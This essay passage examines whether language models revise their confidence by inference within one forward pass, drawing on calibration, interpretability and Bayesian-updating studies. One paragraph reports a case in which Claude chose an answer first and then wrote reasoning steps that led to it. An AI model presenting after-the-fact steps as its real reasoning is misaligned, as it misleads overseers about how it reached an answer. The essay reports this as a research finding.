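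Researchers can also add the calibration themselves. DeepSeek's raw probabilities were so extreme that Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the underlying scores by 29.3. With two options, a rescaled confidence of 75% would correspond to raw odds of about a hundred trillion to one. The rescaled confidence is a much better guide to how often DeepSeek is right, but it comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to DeepSeek's right and wrong answers. In GPT-4o, the rescaled probabilities also predicted abstention better than the raw ones did. This is some reason to think that they are closer to whatever guides the model, which their match with its accuracy would not show.

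## Checking whether a neural network revises its confidence by inference in a single pass

A model's confidence can guide its decisions without being the result of an inference. Suppose we ask a model whether Gottlob lied, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80. When we add to the prompt that the woman was a client and ask again for a one-word answer, the probability falls to 0.30. As in case C, the change takes place inside the network.

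### One pass and many passes

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a *vector*. The vectors then go through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector, partly by *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. This process is one forward pass. To write another token, the model adds the selected token to the text and runs a new pass.

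A single pass resembles Type 1 processing because it takes a fixed number of steps, however hard the question, and the reader sees none of them. A chain of thought resembles Type 2 processing because it can run longer on harder problems, and because the model can reread the intermediate results it has written, much as a person holds them in working memory. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) describes systems built on this comparison, which use a language model as a fast but error-prone System 1 and add a rule-based System 2.

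A single pass is more complex than the comparison suggests. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and read its internal activity layer by layer. The number 21 became prominent first, 42 followed about 8% further through the network, and 49 became the most prominent only in the last layers. The model took these steps before writing anything, in the same order a person would on paper.

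The comparison also leaves out that each token in a chain of thought comes from its own pass. If nothing in one pass could be an inference, we would need to explain how a few hundred passes can together amount to an inference. Broome's blind steps in a long sum raised the same difficulty. Perhaps the inference lies in how the passes are connected, since each can use the output of earlier ones, but the layers of a single pass are connected in a similar way.

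Written steps also don't always produce the answer that follows them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 research, describes a maths problem in which Claude first settled on the number that the calculation should reach and then found steps that led there. The written steps look like careful reasoning, as people's explanations did in Wason and Evans's card experiment.

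Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 1 processing doesn't help much either, because a model doesn't have a small working memory that can fill up. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can use attention to retrieve internal states from anywhere earlier in the text.

### Automatic and widely available processing

We may do better to look for a division within the pass. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel outside awareness, and something becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in Claude models, without claiming that the models have experiences. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average, makes a model more likely to write that token now or later. About 25 of these patterns are typically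 active at once, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. They behave like a workspace only in a band of layers that starts about a third of the way through the network and ends shortly before the output.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks required information about the language, but only naming the author depended on the workspace. Classifying everything in a pass as Type 1 would obscure this difference.

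When the researchers suppressed the ten most active patterns at each position, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the most severe suppression it failed nearly all questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. In ordinary text, some of its predictions reverted to what is likely in general. For example, they no longer reflected the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. We would expect this if clues in the text normally changed the model's probabilities through the workspace, although the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect.

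If the news that the woman was a client enters the workspace, it can affect many of the model's answers at once, such as whether Gottlob lied and whether it would warn Waltraud. If the news works only through a specialised route, it may change one answer and leave the others alone. Comparing the answers can show how widely available the change is, but not whether it was an inference, since on Siegel's account people can infer without knowing what they are responding to.

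Another experiment raises the question of whether the workspace can hold degrees of belief. The researchers fed the network a numerical blend of two country names at the end of sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the start of the workspace, it was close to the activity for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This recalls Frankish's proposal that belief comes in degrees at a basic level and is outright at a higher one. But a blended word creates uncertainty about what the text says, and a network might treat uncertainty about the world differently. When a model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the method showed "forty" together with 39, 41 and 43. The model could be spreading its confidence over several numbers, or it may just represent 40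 as close to 41. The method lists the active concepts without showing how they fit together, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Anthropic did this research on its own models, though Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the workspace, so we can't assume that a change of confidence in case C passes through it.

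### Three things called belief revision

People use "belief revision" for three different changes in a model:

- We add a sentence to the prompt, and the answer changes. The *weights*, the numbers that the network learned in training, stay as they were.
- Engineers change the weights, by further training or by editing them directly, so that the model gives a new answer even to the old prompt.
- The model writes out the revision, for instance "I suspected an affair, but if she was a client, the dinner makes sense", and then answers.

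Case C involves only new text in the prompt. It is easy to apply findings about the other two changes to it by mistake.

Betz and Richardson, for example, studied changes in the weights. They trained small networks on an artificial language used only to rank 200 objects, in sentences that place one object before another. Even after training on consistent texts, the networks had inconsistent degrees of belief. The researchers then trained each network on texts it had generated to express its provisional beliefs, which made its degrees of belief more coherent. When they introduced new evidence, further self-training also spread its consequences to other rankings, in rough agreement with conditionalization. The study is an early demonstration that a network trained only to predict words can revise degrees of belief in an orderly way. But the revision took repeated training, and the networks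 didn't keep their beliefs coherent without self-training, so the study provides little evidence about what a network can do in a single pass.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that editing or retraining a model isn't a rational process for the model itself, because we have only modified it from outside. That is plausible when an engineer overwrites a fact, but less clear for self-training, where the network produces the texts that change it. They also think Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what their evidence would be. People get evidence by observing the world or communicating with others, they say, and language models have no perception. But a prompt that reports what a friend saw looks a lot like communication, so this argument is weaker for case C than for models in general.

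A sceptic might deny that the model revises anything in case C, because it may not have used its earlier confidence of 0.80. It might have worked out 0.30 afresh from everything in the longer prompt, as a second reader would who had never suspected Gottlob. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same number either way, so we can't tell from the number which happened. A weaker objection is that the weights determine both answers in advance, and that deleting the new sentence gives 0.80 again. Conditionalization also fixes the new credence in advance, and we don't conclude that people who follow it never change their minds.

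### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have traced the steps a model takes to reach some conclusions within a single pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but they found activity that represented it and contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced this activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both an intermediate step and a shortcut.

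Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the network, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in two Claude models and 54% in a smaller one. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then found the number. This timing makes it less likely that the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of "6" and that the swap inserted the answer directly.

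These could just be chains of association, in which Dallas activates Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Another experiment gives partial evidence against this. The researchers made the same swap, from France to China for example, in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent, and the model gave the corresponding answer for China. The link between concepts must therefore depend on the question. But the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength, and a rich enough set of associations might respond to pairs of cues in this way.

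Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account suggests that we could test this with a single new statement. We could tell the model that Texas moved its capital to Houston last week, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model relies on a long-trained association, it should still favour Austin. If it combines the news with "Dallas is in Texas", it should switch to Houston, but still answer Sacramento when we ask the same question about Los Angeles.

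These experiments all concern facts. The researchers replaced one intermediate concept with another, but didn't test whether a half-confident intermediate step leads to a half-confident conclusion. Suppose a prompt leaves it 70% likely that a city is in Texas and 30% likely that it is in Oklahoma. If the network reasons with degrees of belief, then when asked for the capital of that city's state, it should give Austin a probability of about 0.7 and Oklahoma City about 0.3. It should also shift towards Oklahoma City if we slightly strengthen the internal activity for Oklahoma. Without such a result, the Dallas study supports inference within a pass but not inference with credences.

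One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to case C because the prompt contains news. They showed the model past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to reply with a single character. After a happy outcome, the model's internal activity featured words like "repeat" and it chose A again, while after a sad one the activity featured "switch" and it chose B. Swapping these patterns reversed the choice, so the news changed a decision through an intermediate state within a single pass. However, the researchers had told the model to consider repeating or switching, and they did not measure its confidence.

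### Confidence before and after evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* measures the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, on science, trivia and arithmetic questions, with and without a passage of evidence. By Bayesian standards, a passage that supports a hypothesis should raise its probability, one that counts against it should lower it, and an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 without a passage. It rose to 0.986 with a helpful passage and fell to 0.875 with one that conflicted with the right answer. But it fell further, to 0.861, with a passage on an unrelated topic.

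This last result is less damaging than it looks. If someone asks for your best guess based on a text about cell biology and then hands you a text about flat tyres, you may well become less sure of what they want. Comparing the averages is also a problem, because they record the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. In one of the study's examples, the model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9 after a good passage, and "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8 after a misleading one. The recorded confidence falls by only 0.1. But someone who is 0.8 confident in chloroplasts can be at most 0.2 confident in mitochondria, so confidence in the original answer has fallen by at least 0.7. To test conditionalization, we have to ask about the same hypothesis every time.

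Imran and colleagues came closer to this by comparing changes in token probabilities with the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. They found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. Token probabilities also suit case C better than stated probabilities, because a model that writes an answer and then a probability has already run several passes, and the later passes have the answer as input.

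### The martingale test

Even when we don't know what a model's probabilities should be, we can check whether they change in a consistent way. Take an ideal observer of a coin who has seen three heads in four tosses. By the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), her credence in heads on the fifth toss is 4/6, or about 0.67. If she then sees heads, her credence in heads on the sixth toss will be 5/7. If she sees tails, it will be 4/7. Before the fifth toss, her expected future credence is therefore:

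2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3.

This equals her present credence, so she can't expect to become more confident in either direction just by waiting. Her credences have the *martingale property*. Suppose another observer also starts at 2/3 but would move to 0.80 after heads and 0.57 after tails. Her expected future credence is about 0.72, so she is treating heads as more likely on the sixth toss than on the fifth, although she knows nothing that distinguishes the two tosses.

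Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by showing models a series of outcomes and letting them generate more. In one experiment, the models saw 50 results of a process like tossing a biased coin. Most models roughly satisfied the property when they generated 25 more results, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more common when they generated 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated the property when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that these models don't learn from prompts in a Bayesian way.

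For case C, the shorter runs matter more. Every generated result comes from a new pass and becomes evidence for later ones, so small errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong in 1% of passes, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 passes and a 63% chance in 100. A model can therefore do poorly over a long run even if it revises well in almost every pass. The models are also several years old, and newer ones might do better.

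The test also assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter. A thinker who suspected that the coin was wearing down could reasonably give different probabilities for the fifth and sixth tosses. And passing doesn't show that a model learns anything, because a program that always answers 0.5 would pass. Falck and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model's uncertainty shrinks as quickly as it should when the data increase. In GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, it shrank more slowly than in a Bayesian model.

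### Structure and strength, or only wording

If a network infers, its confidence should depend on what the evidence implies and how strong it is. A network that only reacts to words should favour "mitochondria" after any passage that mentions mitochondria, whatever the passage says about them. One result in *From Evidence to Belief* seems to fit a reaction to words, because passages that reached the right answer by guesswork or a vague memory raised the models' token probabilities much as proper evidence did. However, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions rose from 73% to 88% with such passages, so it was right to give them some weight, and its mistake, if it made one, was to treat weak evidence as strong.

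The study also varied the strength of the evidence, for example by attributing the same kind of information to an authoritative source or to an anonymous online post. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. We would expect this from inference, but phrases about experts and experiments might also trigger high confidence figures because those phrases are common in confident writing.

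We can separate these explanations by giving the model evidence whose wording suggests one answer but which supports the other. Suppose a model starts out 0.5 confident that Gottlob was in the restaurant. It then learns that a witness says he was, and that this witness is wrong nine times out of ten. Its confidence should fall to 0.1. If the sentence "he was there" simply makes "Yes" more likely, its confidence will rise. We could then change "wrong" to "right" and see whether its confidence goes to 0.9. Reordering or rewording unrelated pieces of evidence should make no difference, except where the wording is itself informative.

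A network that passes all these tests would meet Siegel's and Kornblith's criteria fairly well, because its conclusions would depend on the information and vary with context. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require structured thoughts, which are harder to establish. The network's activity might show that "witness", "wrong" and "restaurant" are all present, but we also need to know whether it represents the witness as wrong or the restaurant as the wrong one. The witness test gives indirect evidence of this structure, because the concepts alone wouldn't determine which way confidence should move.

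Ludwig and Munroe's objection to inference in systems closed to consciousness applies less clearly to networks. When Claude continued a passage and wrapped the lines at the right width, Gurnee and colleagues found no trace of the character count in the workspace. But when they asked Claude for the count, it appeared there and Claude reported it. So information can be absent from a network's workspace and still become available on request. However, the request made the result available, not the process that produced it. A person can likewise report how big something looks without having access to how her visual system worked it out.

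The taking condition is still harder to apply. A model may write that the evidence supports its answer, but it writes this in later passes. To meet Boghossian's condition in case C, the network would have to represent during the pass that the evidence supports the answer, and reach the answer because of that. Researchers could look for such a representation and remove it to see whether the answer changes, but finding one would not settle whether there is a thinker who takes the evidence to support the conclusion.

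### The same evidence with and without written steps

To find out what a chain of thought adds to revision, we should give a model the same evidence in two conditions, asking for a one-token answer in one and a written argument before the answer in the other. The closest experiments measure accuracy or consistency, not how far confidence moves. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, Claude's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell a lot if it had to answer directly, but considerably less if it could write out its working. Writing seems to store results that the workspace would otherwise have to hold. Yamin and colleagues also found that written reasoning helped capable models act on their own stated probabilities.

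A model's confidence doesn't always reflect whether any working has been done. In *From Evidence to Belief*, GPT-4o got only 24% of arithmetic problems right without an explanation, but its average confidence was 0.924. With the correct explanation in the prompt, it got 97% right, and its average confidence rose only to 0.991.

A proper comparison between a single pass and a chain of thought would use problems with a known correct posterior and vary the strength of the evidence. It would also run the chain-of-thought condition many times and examine each run, since an average of 0.68 can come from runs that were each certain, but of different answers. In that case, a single pass might represent uncertainty better than a chain of thought, even if it is right less often. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control, because extra tokens also give the model extra passes.

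### Is a posterior over hidden states a credence?

Researchers have also looked for the probabilities themselves in a network's activity. For example, a machine that prints letters might be either working or faulty. It prints B 10% of the time when working and 50% of the time when faulty, and it has a 10% chance of switching condition between letters. If you start with a credence of 0.5 that it is faulty and see a B, your credence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. It should then fall to about 0.77 because the machine may switch before the next letter.

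In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small networks solely to predict the next symbol from sources with hidden states like these. They calculated the correct probabilities of the hidden states after each sequence and found that a linear formula could recover them from the network's activity. For a source with three hidden states, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the activity. The activity also distinguished sequences that call for the same next prediction but different later ones. This is similar to the difference between Li and colleagues' two observers of a coin, who give the same answer but will respond differently to new tosses.

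This is some of the best evidence that a single pass can produce graded states that change with the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. But the network may reach them without revising an earlier credence. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines networks with a single layer. Attention in such a network combines information from all the earlier symbols in parallel, so it can't first work out the posterior after nine symbols and then adjust it for the tenth. This parallel computation still approximates the result of Bayesian updating. In networks with more layers, later layers refine the approximation.

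This is a difficulty under the working definition of reasoning, because a one-layer network seems to go straight from symbols to a posterior, like the observer in case B if the blur acts on her directly. A large language model has more room for intermediate states, as the Dallas example shows, but we would have to show that those states are credences too.

It is also unclear what the posterior is about. We describe it as the probability that the machine is faulty, but the network may not represent machines at all. Its state may only summarise the symbols so far in a way that helps predict the next ones. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, this state isn't a belief, because the training rewarded good predictions rather than truth. A functionalist would worry less about the training, but would point out that the state guides only the prediction of symbols and doesn't combine with any goal to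 guide decisions, such as whether to call a mechanic.

In a language model, the hidden states could be facts about the text, such as whether it is a news report or the opening of a novel. In a novel, a scene with a fiancé and another woman in a dingy restaurant usually matters to the plot. A model could therefore give a high probability to "Yes, he lied" because it expects the story to turn out that way, however common innocent dinners are in real life. We can test for this by describing a population of 20,000 travelling fiancés and stating how often friends spot liars and honest men. If we then change only the number of liars, from 1,000 to 200, the story stays the same, but the model's one-token confidence that Gottlob lied should fall from about 0.68 to about 0.29 if it is using the stated numbers.
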